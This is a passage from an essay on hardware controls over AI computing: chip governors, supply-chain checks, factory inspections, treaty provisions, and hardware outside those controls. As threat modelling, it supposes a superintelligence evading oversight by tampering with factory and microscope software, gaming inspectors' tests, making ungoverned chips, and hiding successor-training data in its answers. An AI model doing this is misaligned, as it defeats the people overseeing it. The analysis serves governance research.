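| The factory built the circuit in the proof | Nothing without inspection of the chips |
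| Every relevant chip has the governor | Nothing |

This progress therefore solves most of one part of the integrity problem, showing that a small circuit's design matches its specification. The essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* (2025) makes the same distinction for software, where a proof can show that a program meets its specification but not that the specification matches the world.

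Better AI may also make the remaining gap more dangerous, because a system that can find proofs can also search for physical effects that the proofs leave out. If the governor's logic is flawless, an AI trying to escape has more reason to influence the factory so that it builds a different circuit.

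## When the AI influences chip manufacturing and supply

A chip factory could undermine a settlement by building governed chips that depart from their agreed design. An AI might cause this failure of integrity by influencing one factory's software, and inspectors look for it by examining chips. A factory could also build chips with no governor at all. Inspectors look for this failure of coverage by tracking factories, machines and materials. To cause it, an AI would need a factory whose operators were willing to make the chips or were deceived into making them, or a factory of its own.

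### From the layout to the data centre

After designers finish a chip's layout, they hand it over to other companies, and at each later step the governor can end up different from its design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a check for most of these steps.

| Stage | What could go wrong | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the layout | Someone alters the file on its way to the foundry or in the foundry's storage | Compare finished chips with the original layout |
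| Making masks and printing | An altered mask repeats the same change on every chip | Lock the machines to the agreed design unless an international representative approves another |
| Testing | A dishonest tester passes bad chips | Send chips at random to testing sites that the manufacturer does not run |
| Packaging | Someone copies the chip's secret key or weakens its enclosure | Use cameras, background checks and resident inspectors from each bloc |
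| Shipping | Someone swaps the devices or opens them | Ship in tamper-evident packaging, and give each customer a random mix of devices |

An attacker would have to get past several of these checks in turn, which the report describes as extremely difficult even for a small number of chips. That judgement is reasonable for human spies, who would need a different accomplice at each site. It is less convincing if one AI writes the software that runs the machines, assigns chips to testers and analyses the results, because the checks would then no longer be independent. The earlier paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed chips that log their own use, left supply-chain attacks out of its scope and called them a major global issue.

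### Comparing chips with their layouts

The most direct check is to photograph a finished chip and compare it with the layout. Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and colleagues tried this on chips from four generations of manufacturing, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) describes how they did it. They could not add Trojans to chips that already existed, so one researcher secretly made small changes to the design files instead. The others ground and etched the chips down to their lowest layers, took several thousand pictures with an electron microscope, and had software compare each standard cell with the layout. (A standard cell is a small ready-made circuit that does one logical job.)

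They found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The software also raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or about one in 3,000.

As with Trojan detectors, false alarms are easy to handle on a small governor, because a circuit of 9,000 cells would produce about three. A person spending ten seconds on each cell could check the circuit without software in 25 hours, but would need nearly 1,300 years to check an AI chip with four billion cells.

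The results are much weaker evidence about current manufacturing. TSMC, the dominant chip foundry, earned 79 per cent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from processes labelled 7 nanometres or smaller, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Those processes are several generations newer than the one on which the team began to miss changes.

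Puschner's team hoped that cleaner rooms and better microscopes would fix the problem, but in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) doubt that this would be enough. They analysed the same images with a better method and found all the original changes. But those changes were fairly crude, and some cells that do different jobs look almost identical in the images. These lookalikes were most common at 28 nanometres, and they resulted mainly from the design of the cells, not from blurred images. The 37 out of 40 result therefore measures how well inspectors do against an attacker who isn't trying very hard to hide.

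Designers can remove much of this danger by leaving the lookalike cells out of high-security circuits, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to add very little overhead. However, they considered only attackers who swap one standard cell for another. If a foundry can change anything, including the materials, they see no practical defence.

It may be best to avoid the newest processes when making a governor. Petrie and Aarne say that the guarantee processor could be a separate small chip in the same package, so a foundry could make it with a 40- or 90-nanometre process, whose features inspectors can see clearly. It would be slower, so it could check licences and authentication codes but probably not inspect all the data going in and out of a modern AI chip. A separate governor is also easier for a dishonest factory to leave out.

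### When the microscope is compromised

Inspectors cannot photograph every chip in this way, because the process destroys the chip. X-rays can leave a chip intact, but current methods either lack the resolution or need a particle accelerator. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) adds that the strongest methods take so much time, equipment and skill that laboratories usually reserve them for small samples and parts they already suspect.

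An altered mask changes every chip it prints, so a small sample is enough to catch it. If each inspection with an untampered microscope has a 90 per cent chance of revealing the change, and the inspections are independent, inspecting three chips gives a 99.9 per cent chance of finding it. But if an AI has altered the microscope's software to display the expected picture, no number of inspections will reveal the change. A second microscope that the AI can't access would therefore be a better use of money than a larger sample.

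The AI also must not control which chips are inspected. If it knew in advance which ones the inspectors would take, it could avoid detection by altering only the others. Dice rolled in front of both sides would select the chips more reliably than a computer's random numbers.

Inspectors might test a microscope by giving it chips that they had altered themselves. This would expose a faulty microscope, but not necessarily one that an AI had compromised. The AI can tell its own changes from the inspectors', so it could pass the test by reporting every planted change and hiding only its own.

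A better defence, as with design tools, is to preserve old microscopes and the computers that process their images. Old instruments work best on large features, which is another reason to build the governor with an old manufacturing process. Inspectors could learn little about the AI chip beside the governor with these instruments, so the governor would have to treat that chip as untrustworthy.

### A few companies make nearly all the chips

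To make chips without governors, an AI would need access to an industry that very few companies control. TSMC had 72.5 per cent of global foundry sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9 per cent, and China's SMIC was third with 5.4 per cent. The ten largest firms together had 96.5 per cent.

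Those figures cover contract manufacturing of every kind, from power controllers to phone chips. AI chips depend on even fewer suppliers. Yudkowsky and Soares's book website, If Anyone Builds It, estimates that TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced AI processors, and that probably only two or three plants support the process used for most of them. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips.

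Ansari warns that hardware governance depends on this concentration, which may not last. So far, TSMC's lead has grown, with its share of foundry sales rising from 64.4 per cent in 2024 to 69.9 per cent in 2025 (Chang and Huang, 2026, *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*). But SMIC's sales rose by 20 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, faster than TSMC's. Sales are also a poor measure of who could leave an agreement, because a country could supply its own AI projects while its share of the world market was still small.

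Concentrating chip manufacturing in a few places makes it easier to inspect, but it also makes each place more valuable to an attacker. An AI that gained influence over TSMC's production software would reach most of the world's advanced chips through one company.

### How long a new supply chain would take

Software already runs much of a modern chip factory. Overhead vehicles carry wafers between machines, scheduling programs decide where each wafer goes next, and control programs adjust the machines after each set of measurements. People still install and repair the equipment and work out why a process has started to fail. An AI could therefore influence an existing factory without robots, but it would need human workers, or much more capable robots, to build another.

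Building an advanced chip factory is slow even for experts. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, although it already knew the process and could buy the machines. Someone who could not buy the machines would have to develop them too. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers did not use EUV in volume until 2019. It is also expensive. TSMC spent $40.64 billion on factories and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, and a complete rival industry would also need its own toolmakers and memory producers.

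Researchers disagree about how quickly a determined state could catch up in chipmaking. In Ansari's survey of the debate about China, Belfield considers self-sufficiency years or even decades away, while Cheung points to Chinese-made chips that nearly match recent Western designs. Ansari also cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by pushing the rival to develop its own technology faster. A settlement that limited an AI's computing power could have the same effect, because a stricter limit would give the AI more to gain from having its own factory.

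Advanced AI would shorten these times, but nobody knows by how much. It could design equipment, diagnose faults and direct inexperienced workers, but it could not skip the physical steps. A wafer spends about three months in a leading factory, so a team that needed ten full rounds of trial and error to perfect a process would take two and a half years. An AI that learned enough from three rounds would take nine months. It might finish sooner by running many experiments at once or by testing individual steps instead of whole chips.

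The new industry's growth rate would then matter as much as its start date. Suppose an AI began with a thousandth of today's chip output. It would need about 20 years to match today's level if its output doubled every two years, but two and a half years if robots built most of the new factories and output doubled every three months.

All these estimates assume that the AI starts from nothing. If it could get an existing factory to make a different chip, it would need only a design, a set of masks and a few months of production. In one of the AI Futures Project's scenarios, three AIs use existing factories to replace most of the world's AI chips in nearly a year. That timeline is fictional, but it is a more relevant comparison than the decades it took to develop EUV.

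### Leaving by making new chips

Petrie and colleagues concede that states with chip factories could gradually leave a flexHEG agreement by making chips without governors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that countries would therefore have to keep renegotiating which chips need governors. Rules enforced by hardware would then last only as long as every party with a chip factory still wanted them.

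This weakness is tolerable between states because a state that starts making ungoverned chips needs time to build up a useful number, and others can respond with sanctions or by leaving the agreement themselves. If an AI could make its own chips, humans would have the same warning time but perhaps no effective response. The AI might move its important work to new chips while every governor on the old ones still worked.

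The warning might also be short. A standard wafer has room for roughly 60 chips the size of an H100. If 50 of them work, 200 wafers yield 10,000 chips, and a factory that processes 10,000 wafers a month handles 200 in about 14 hours. Inspectors who only checked that a factory was making approved products most of the time could easily miss a run that short. They would need to account for every wafer, as nuclear inspectors account for fuel. They could also count memory stacks as a second check, since each H100 uses five.

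Another response is to put governors on the machines that make chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests locking the equipment in plants that make guarantee processors to an approved design, and a settlement could extend this to every lithography machine capable of printing AI chips. There are far fewer of these machines than chips, and they are much harder to hide or replace. The locks would slow an AI that wanted to leave the settlement, because it would first have to build unlocked machines. But the locks would also need honest makers and inspectors, and they would no longer bind an AI that could build its own lithography machines.

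### The old chips

Even if no new ungoverned chips appeared, the old ones would remain. If total computing power triples every year and every new chip has a governor, the old chips' share falls to a third after one year and to about 4 per cent after three.

Tripling is plausible at present. Market Business News reports that TSMC's dollar sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 41 per cent higher than a year earlier. Sales for high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose by 22 per cent in that quarter alone, a rate that would multiply them by 2.2 over a year. Computing power should grow faster than sales, because newer chips usually do more computation per dollar. Ansari cites a higher estimate, that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled every year, though this describes the largest projects and not the world's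 total.

| Yearly growth in total computing power | Old chips' share after one year | After three years | Time until the share is 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50 per cent | 12.5 per cent | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 33 per cent | 3.7 per cent | 4.2 years |
| 4 times | 25 per cent | 1.6 per cent | 3.3 years |

The amount of old computing power falls only when chips wear out or someone removes them. Suppose there are 10 million H100-equivalents without governors on the day the rule takes effect. If the total stock triples each year, they will be a small part of 270 million after three years. Together they could still perform 10²⁶ operations in under three hours, and an AI that controlled just 1 per cent of them could do it in 12 days. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given task each year, the old chips could do as much after three years as 80 million could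 have done at the start.

Wear helps by removing old chips, but only slowly. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, about half would be left after three years and about a tenth after ten.

Delay has a much larger effect. CNAS estimates that developing governors would take 18 months to four years. If the number of ungoverned chips tripled each year, 10 million would become 52 million after 18 months and 810 million after four years. The ungoverned share would then fall just as quickly as before, but there would be up to 81 times as many ungoverned chips.

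A small leak matters too. If 1 per cent of new chips lacked governors, their combined computing power would exceed that of the entire old stock after a little over four years, and from then on most ungoverned computing power would come from new chips.

Whether the share or the amount of ungoverned computing power matters more depends on what is running on the governed chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that whoever has the most computing power will stay ahead and use that lead for defence, so a small ungoverned share would be manageable. This argument is good when the danger comes from a terrorist group or a minor state, but it fails if the AI that humans are worried about also runs on the governed chips, because humans could not then rely on those chips for defence. They would have to keep the amount of ungoverned computing power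 below what the AI would need to act freely.

### Moving the chips and watching the factories

Controlling the old stock therefore requires finding it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, describe how states might do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft treaty is meant to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, but a settlement to bind an existing one would face the same practical problems.

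Article V covers existing chips. Countries would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) to declared sites open to inspectors. They would register the chips' locations, types and serial numbers and update the register at least every 90 days. Moving a chip would require two weeks' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

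Scher and colleagues chose consolidation because on-chip governors are not ready. They expect good ones to take another two to five years, and think that fitting them to existing chips could then take one to two years if inspectors already know where the chips are. Until then, inspectors need physical access to the hardware.

The limit of 16 is based on how long training takes. With 16 H100s, a developer would need about a week to reach 10²² operations, where the treaty's monitoring begins, and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. Such small groups would be hard to find. *If Anyone Builds It* says that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but that it is unclear whether sites with 1,000 are, and that detection may become quite difficult below 100. To find the smallest sites, governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews and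 whistleblowers.

A superintelligence that already exists may not need to train anything. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. The treaty forbids people from linking small groups of chips to evade the limit, but an AI might be able to run a separate copy of itself on each group. A settlement would have to base its limit on what it takes to run the AI, and that limit might be too low to enforce.

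Article VI deals with new chips. Monitoring would cover key equipment such as EUV machines, the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, and the packaging, testing and assembly of chips into servers. Member states could normally expect approval to buy AI chips from each other, but not the machines that make them. Chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce them for many. The treaty's notes single out the danger that a country might join, build up its chip industry and then withdraw.

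This is the exit problem described in the flexHEG papers. The treaty addresses it by stopping the ability to leave from spreading. In a settlement, this would mean never letting the AI own or operate the equipment. Ownership is easy to check, but operation is not, because people may run the factory with software the AI wrote. Humans would probably have to keep AI-written software out of the most important machines and accept lower output as a result.

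If monitoring proved impossible, the fallback would be to ban the production of AI chips. Inspectors would not have to tell good chips from bad, because any new AI chip would be a violation. But a ban would also prevent new chips with governors from reducing the ungoverned share. If the ban came before governors were ready, that share would stay at 100 per cent until people fitted governors to the old chips or destroyed them.

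Scher and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI could make their agreement less effective. They also expect that delay would make hardware more likely to spread and supply-chain bottlenecks more likely to loosen. Both changes would be further along by the time a superintelligence was ready to negotiate.

The AI might welcome inspections of chip factories, because humans, too, could break the settlement by secretly making ungoverned chips for a rival AI. It would find consolidation harder to accept, because the treaty puts chips in declared sites partly to make them easier to disable.

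## Computing on hardware the constraints do not cover

Chip registers, factory inspections and locked lithography machines all apply to hardware that people recognise as AI chips. A superintelligence might not need those chips. It could pool processors that people bought for other purposes, or build computers that use light, analogue circuits or living cells. It could also find ways to do the same work with less computation, and machines that are too weak to matter today would then matter.

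### Graphics cards joined over the internet

The nearest substitute for an AI chip is a graphics card. Nvidia's RTX 4090, made for computer games, does the arithmetic of AI training at roughly a sixth of the speed of the company's H100 AI chip. Linking many cards over home internet connections is harder, because those connections carry data thousands of times more slowly than the links between chips in a data centre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, over typical home connections would take 5,000 years using the simplest method.

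Developers avoid most of this traffic by letting each site work alone for longer and send less. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run up to that time. About 17 sites at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained a 72-billion-parameter model. Each site adjusted its own copy for 30 steps, then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes and saved the rest for later rounds. It rounded each change it sent to two bits and added 12 bits to mark its position, so each took 14 bits instead of 32. This cut the data sent per round 146-fold (4,096/64 × 32/14), on top of the 30-fold saving from sending less often.

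The sites spent about 70 seconds exchanging data for every 20 minutes of computing. The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. The run took about 5 × 10²³ operations, estimated by the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each word or part of a word in the training text. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need a year to perform that many operations.

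Cheaper hardware can also train large models. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days on 330 outside machines, most with gaming or workstation cards, plus some machines of their own. About 60 of the outside machines took part at any one time. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. The run performed 3.1 × 10²² operations, about as many as nine H100s at full speed would perform in the same 40 days. It got 63 per cent as much training from each unit of computing power as a central H100 system.

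Neither run comes close to the leading models in computing power. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs had used about a thousandth of the computing power of the largest centralised ones. The computing power of internet runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models, but Epoch AI still thought them unlikely to catch up this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at the equivalent of about 2,500 H100s. Spreading the work across sites is also less efficient, and by a rough extrapolation, a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a central one.

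The main limit on growth is therefore how many owners will lend their machines. A superintelligence would not need volunteers, because it could rent machines under false names or break into them. Methods also keep improving. *SPICE* (2026), for instance, gets better results on slow connections by exchanging fewer numbers with more partners.

*Article II* of the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) covers such pools by applying its limit of 16 H100s to chips in different places if people have networked them to work together. Finding such a group is harder. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says that central training sites are easy to detect, but that the new methods remove the need for them. Ansari notes that one early run exchanged data only once every 38 minutes, which would make its traffic easier to disguise. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing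 Window*, suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, but concedes that a competent adversary might hide the transfers.

Slow connections between sites would hamper an AI secretly training a successor, but would not stop it from running a separate copy of itself at each site. Barnett estimates that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 chips can run on a few chips.

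### Reprogrammable chips and older factories

A field-programmable gate array is a chip with no fixed function. Its owner can rewire its small logic blocks by loading a file, so an AI could turn one into an AI processor without a factory's help. The maker could not easily build in a counter for AI operations, because it does not know what circuit the owner will load. *LUT-LLM* (2025) reports running a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on such a chip, using less energy than Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, would use.

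This flexibility takes up a lot of space. In 2007, Kuon and Rose found that ordinary logic needed about 35 times as much area on a reprogrammable chip as on a fixed one. Even Intel's Stratix 10 NX, which has special blocks for AI arithmetic, processes 8-bit numbers at about a fourteenth of an H100's speed. The most powerful reprogrammable chips also come from advanced factories that inspectors would already be watching. These chips could add to a hidden stock of hardware, but an AI could not easily make more of them.

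Chips from older factories are a bigger gap. Article II defines advanced chips as those made with a 28-nanometre process or a newer one, and AI chips as a subset of those, so a 40-nanometre chip would not count as an AI chip, whatever it did. Companies have little reason to build AI chips with such old processes now, so the best evidence of how they would perform is a decade old. Google's first AI chip, made with a 28-nanometre process, performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about a twentieth of an H100's rate.

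Suppose a 40-nanometre factory made a chip similar to Google's that ran half as fast. About 700 of them would match the 8-bit speed of 16 H100s. They would fit on four or five wafers and use at least 50 kilowatts. They would be much slower at most real work, because Google's chip read its memory about 100 times more slowly than an H100 does. Google also designed its chip only to run models, not to train them. An AI with access to an old factory could still get useful computing power from it, and there are many more old factories than new ones.

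### Light, analogue circuits and living cells

Photonic computers do arithmetic with light. They split and recombine beams so that the brightness of the output gives the results of many multiplications at once. In 2025, the American company Lightmatter reported a photonic processor that ran standard image and language models at 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts. The processor has a fifteenth of an H100's speed and does a little over half as much work per watt.

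Research devices are usually much weaker. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) surveys systems that recognised vowels, handwritten digits and speech. One of them, a stack of 3D-printed layers, sorted digits with almost no power beyond the light passing through it, but nobody could change its function after printing. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) estimates that its design would use 36.5 picojoules for each multiplication and addition, about 26 times as much as an H100 at full speed. Nearly three-quarters of the power would go to heaters that tune the light paths. Even if the heaters used no power, the design would need about seven times as much energy as an H100.

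Light is also hard to store, so photonic machines keep converting signals to electricity and back. *Metadevices that compute* (2026) predicts that large machines will combine optics with electronics. An AI that computed with light would still need ordinary chips for memory and control, though perhaps fewer.

Analogue electronic chips represent numbers as physical quantities, such as how well a component conducts, and add them by combining currents. In 2025, a team at Peking University used such chips to solve equations with 16-by-16 matrices to 24-bit precision. An H100 routinely handles matrices with thousands of rows. The main obstacle is noise, because each extra bit of precision halves the error the circuit can tolerate.

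Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons that stay idle until a signal arrives. Intel says its Hala Point system, announced in 2024, can perform 20 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second on 2,600 watts. About ten H100s would match that rate but use more than twice the power. This is the strongest of these results, but the chips come from an advanced factory and their software is immature. A superintelligence could probably write the software much sooner than it could replace the factory.

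Growing living neurons doesn't require a chip factory. In 2025, the Australian company Cortical Labs began selling a computer with about 800,000 human neurons on a chip. An earlier version had learned to play the video game Pong. The human brain has about 100,000 times as many neurons. The cells in the computer live for up to six months and need a constant supply of nutrients. Each new culture has to learn every task from scratch because nobody can copy what one culture has learned into another.

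No alternative is close to replacing the H100, and Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. That record comes from human engineers, so it is only weak evidence about a superintelligence, although experiments would take time for an AI too.

### Why coverage falls even if nobody builds anything

Coverage depends on which hardware is relevant, meaning hardware an AI could use to do something dangerous. Each year, better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. More machines therefore become relevant, and coverage falls even if nobody makes or hides any chips.

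Sixteen H100s, the most that the treaty leaves unmonitored, can perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year. A task that needs 10²⁷ operations today requires 2,000 times that many. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses a historical estimate that the number of operations needed for a given task falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the sixteen chips could complete the task in a year's computing about seven years from now (log 2,000 ÷ log 3).

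The current best estimate, a guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is that compute needs fall faster, by about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At that rate, the seven years become 3.3, with a range from 1.9 to 11. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a higher figure by measuring how quickly models trained with less compute match a level that others have already reached.

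Progress is likely to be slower on small hardware because some improvements help large training runs most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer's advantage was 6-fold in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold in one of 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper's results imply a yearly gain of about 2.2 times for large runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that someone restricted to a small, fixed budget would see efficiency double only about every 13 months.

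| Yearly fall in computation needed | Basis | Years until 16 H100s can do today's 10²⁷-operation task |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Forethought, for a small fixed budget | 11.9 |
| 2.2 times | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 9.5 |
| 3 times | Historical estimate in the draft agreement | 6.9 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 3.3 |
| 50 times | Epoch AI, top of the range | 1.9 |
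| 60 times | MIRI | 1.9 |

All these rates come from sparse data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), direct estimates of the ability gained each year on a fixed budget differ by a factor of 16. The rates also describe a period when human researchers had growing budgets. Progress might slow if those researchers stopped, or speed up greatly if a superintelligence took over their work.

Sufficient coverage becomes much harder to achieve as tasks need less computation. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI computing power at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. To keep a 10²⁷-operation task out of reach for a year, governors would have had to cover 99.8 per cent of that stock. If the computation needed for the task fell tenfold a year and the stock stayed the same, the required coverage would rise to 99.98 per cent after one year and 99.998 per cent after two.

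The treaty could respond by lowering its limit on unmonitored groups of chips. But to keep up with a tenfold fall each year, the limit would have to drop from 16 H100s to 0.16 after two years, which is about one gaming card. Barnett says that controlling AI through hardware would probably become infeasible if a single consumer card were enough to train a dangerous model. Inspectors can try to find hidden chips but cannot make people or AIs forget a method, and Barnett rates progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse.

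Running a model also takes less computation over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to run a model of a given ability by a factor of 3.2 each year. At that rate, hardware that can run one copy of an AI today could run 33 copies of an equally able one in three years.

### What the brain shows is possible

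The human brain is evidence that intelligence can run on little hardware. It uses about 20 watts, weighs about 1.4 kilograms and consists mostly of common elements. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He found figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and thought there was a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

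By the central estimate, one H100 already matches the brain's computation but uses 35 times as much power. If the true figure is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, matching the brain would take 100 H100s, which would use 70 kilowatts.

Sixteen H100s also seem sufficient for learning. Thirty years at 10¹⁵ operations a second comes to about 10²⁴ operations, which is the draft treaty's limit for training runs, and 16 H100s could perform that many in two years. There is therefore no physical reason to think that 16 H100s are too few for a human-level AI, or even a much more capable one.

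The brain shows that an efficient design exists, but not how to find or manufacture it, so building such a machine may take a long time. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce brains, and each one grows from a cell whose workings engineers can only partly imitate. Carlsmith's figure covers only the hardware, and he warns that the software may be very hard to create. The 30 years of learning also exclude whatever evolution had already built into the brain. A superintelligence might solve these problems faster than people could, but we can't infer from the brain how much faster.

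### The thermodynamic minimum

Ordinary computing erases bits, which requires a minimum amount of energy. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. This reduces the disorder of the memory, so the surroundings must absorb heat and become at least that much more disordered. The minimum heat is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit.

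An H100 at full speed uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. How far this is above the minimum depends on how many bits each operation erases. If it erases only the 16 bits of one number, the H100 uses about 15 million times the minimum. If the intermediate steps bring the total to 1,000 bits, it uses about 250,000 times the minimum.

Conventional silicon will probably never get close to this limit. In 2023, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that it could become roughly 200 times more efficient. Other technologies might go further. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in principle use less energy than the minimum for ordinary machines.

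A limit on energy would therefore restrict computation on any ordinary hardware, but very loosely. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, a machine running at the thermodynamic minimum could do the work of 7,000 H100s on 20 watts, the power a human brain uses.

### What inspectors can watch on any hardware

Energy and heat are still the most general signs of computing. Ansari considers electricity meters and infrared cameras ready to detect large sites, but they cannot show what a site is computing. Nobody has published how often other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, would set off a false alarm for AI training. Meters and cameras are also of little use for detecting small sites. Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts before cooling, as much as a common home charger for an electric car. A machine as efficient as the brain would give off less heat than a person.

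The materials and equipment for computing are easiest to track for silicon, because the most advanced chips need rare machines and special memory. Photonic computers need lasers and light modulators, which telecommunications companies buy in large numbers, and living computers need incubators and nutrient solutions, which hospitals and laboratories everywhere buy. Inspectors can track only the materials they know are useful for computing, and a superintelligence might find a use for others.

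Finally, auditors could watch what the AI does in the world, looking for purchases and construction that nobody can explain. Whatever hardware it runs on, an AI that wants more than its share eventually has to buy land, move money, recruit people, or build factories and robots. These may be the most dependable signs, but they come late, since research and planning might leave no such signs until the AI was ready to act. An AI could also act through companies whose staff did not know whom they worked for.

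### Restricting the research

The MIRI draft tries to block these routes in advance. Article VIII restricts research on more efficient AI methods, training across many sites or on consumer hardware, kinds of AI other than machine learning, chip manufacturing, and better AI chips. The treaty's agency would class each project as banned or controlled, and could revise these categories as the technology changed. Governments would have to monitor controlled projects. Article II also covers non-AI hardware that could be adapted for AI, provided its chips are advanced enough.

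*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives three reasons for such an unusual step. Steady progress would eventually make home computers dangerous. Progress can also come suddenly, as when the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, which is roughly two years of ordinary improvement. And a completely different kind of AI might need far less hardware from the start.

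Governments would enforce the restrictions by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and checking that permitted training runs used only approved methods. The small number of people with the necessary skills, thousands or tens of thousands by the agreement's estimate, makes this more practical. Barnett adds that a secret project would have trouble recruiting the best of them unnoticed.

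These checks would largely fail against an AI that did the research itself, because it would have no colleagues to report it and would not need to recruit anyone. Barnett accepts that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI could automate their work. The draft agreement aims to halt development before then, but a settlement with a superintelligence would begin afterward. The AI could work on better algorithms within its agreed share of computing power, and a governor that counts operations could not distinguish this work from permitted mathematics.

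Restrictions would work better on research that needs physical experiments. A new way of making chips requires laboratories, materials and repeated trials, all of which inspectors can look for. Some new algorithms show their value only in large training runs, so governors that limit such runs will make them harder to find. This protection may be weak, because Epoch AI thinks automated researchers could plausibly find ways around a shortage of computing power. The parts of Article VIII that deal with manufacturing would therefore remain much more effective than those that deal with algorithms.

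### Governing only the frontier

Petrie and colleagues would use flexHEG only for the most demanding AI projects and leave the rest to intelligence agencies. The agencies would use AI to help look for terrorists and others who stockpiled ordinary chips.

As with the old chips, this approach is reasonable against people with weaker AI, but not against a superintelligence that is itself one of the parties. Intelligence agencies are good at finding people who travel, talk and buy things, but an AI might do little of this until it was ready. The agencies would also need help from another AI that was nearly as capable as the one they were watching and had no reason to side with it.

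Under the flexHEG design, governed chips could encrypt an AI model so that only other governed chips could run it. The AI could not then move to a gaming card or an old chip, so humans would not have to find every uncovered chip.

The encryption would have to work from the beginning of training. Barnett points out that training normally leaves copies of a model on many chips, and that nobody can yet prove that a developer has deleted them all. The largest open models take up about a terabyte. At the upload speed that Lidin and colleagues assumed for each site, someone could upload an unencrypted copy of that size in about 20 hours.

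The AI might not need to move its own files, because it could train a successor through its answers. A small model can learn from a larger one's answers. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability after training with about 3 per cent of the computing power. A superintelligence could hide training material for a successor in its answers to people, and someone outside could use them, knowingly or not, to train a model on uncovered hardware. Humans could reduce this danger by limiting how much the AI wrote and who could read it, but that would also make the AI much less useful.
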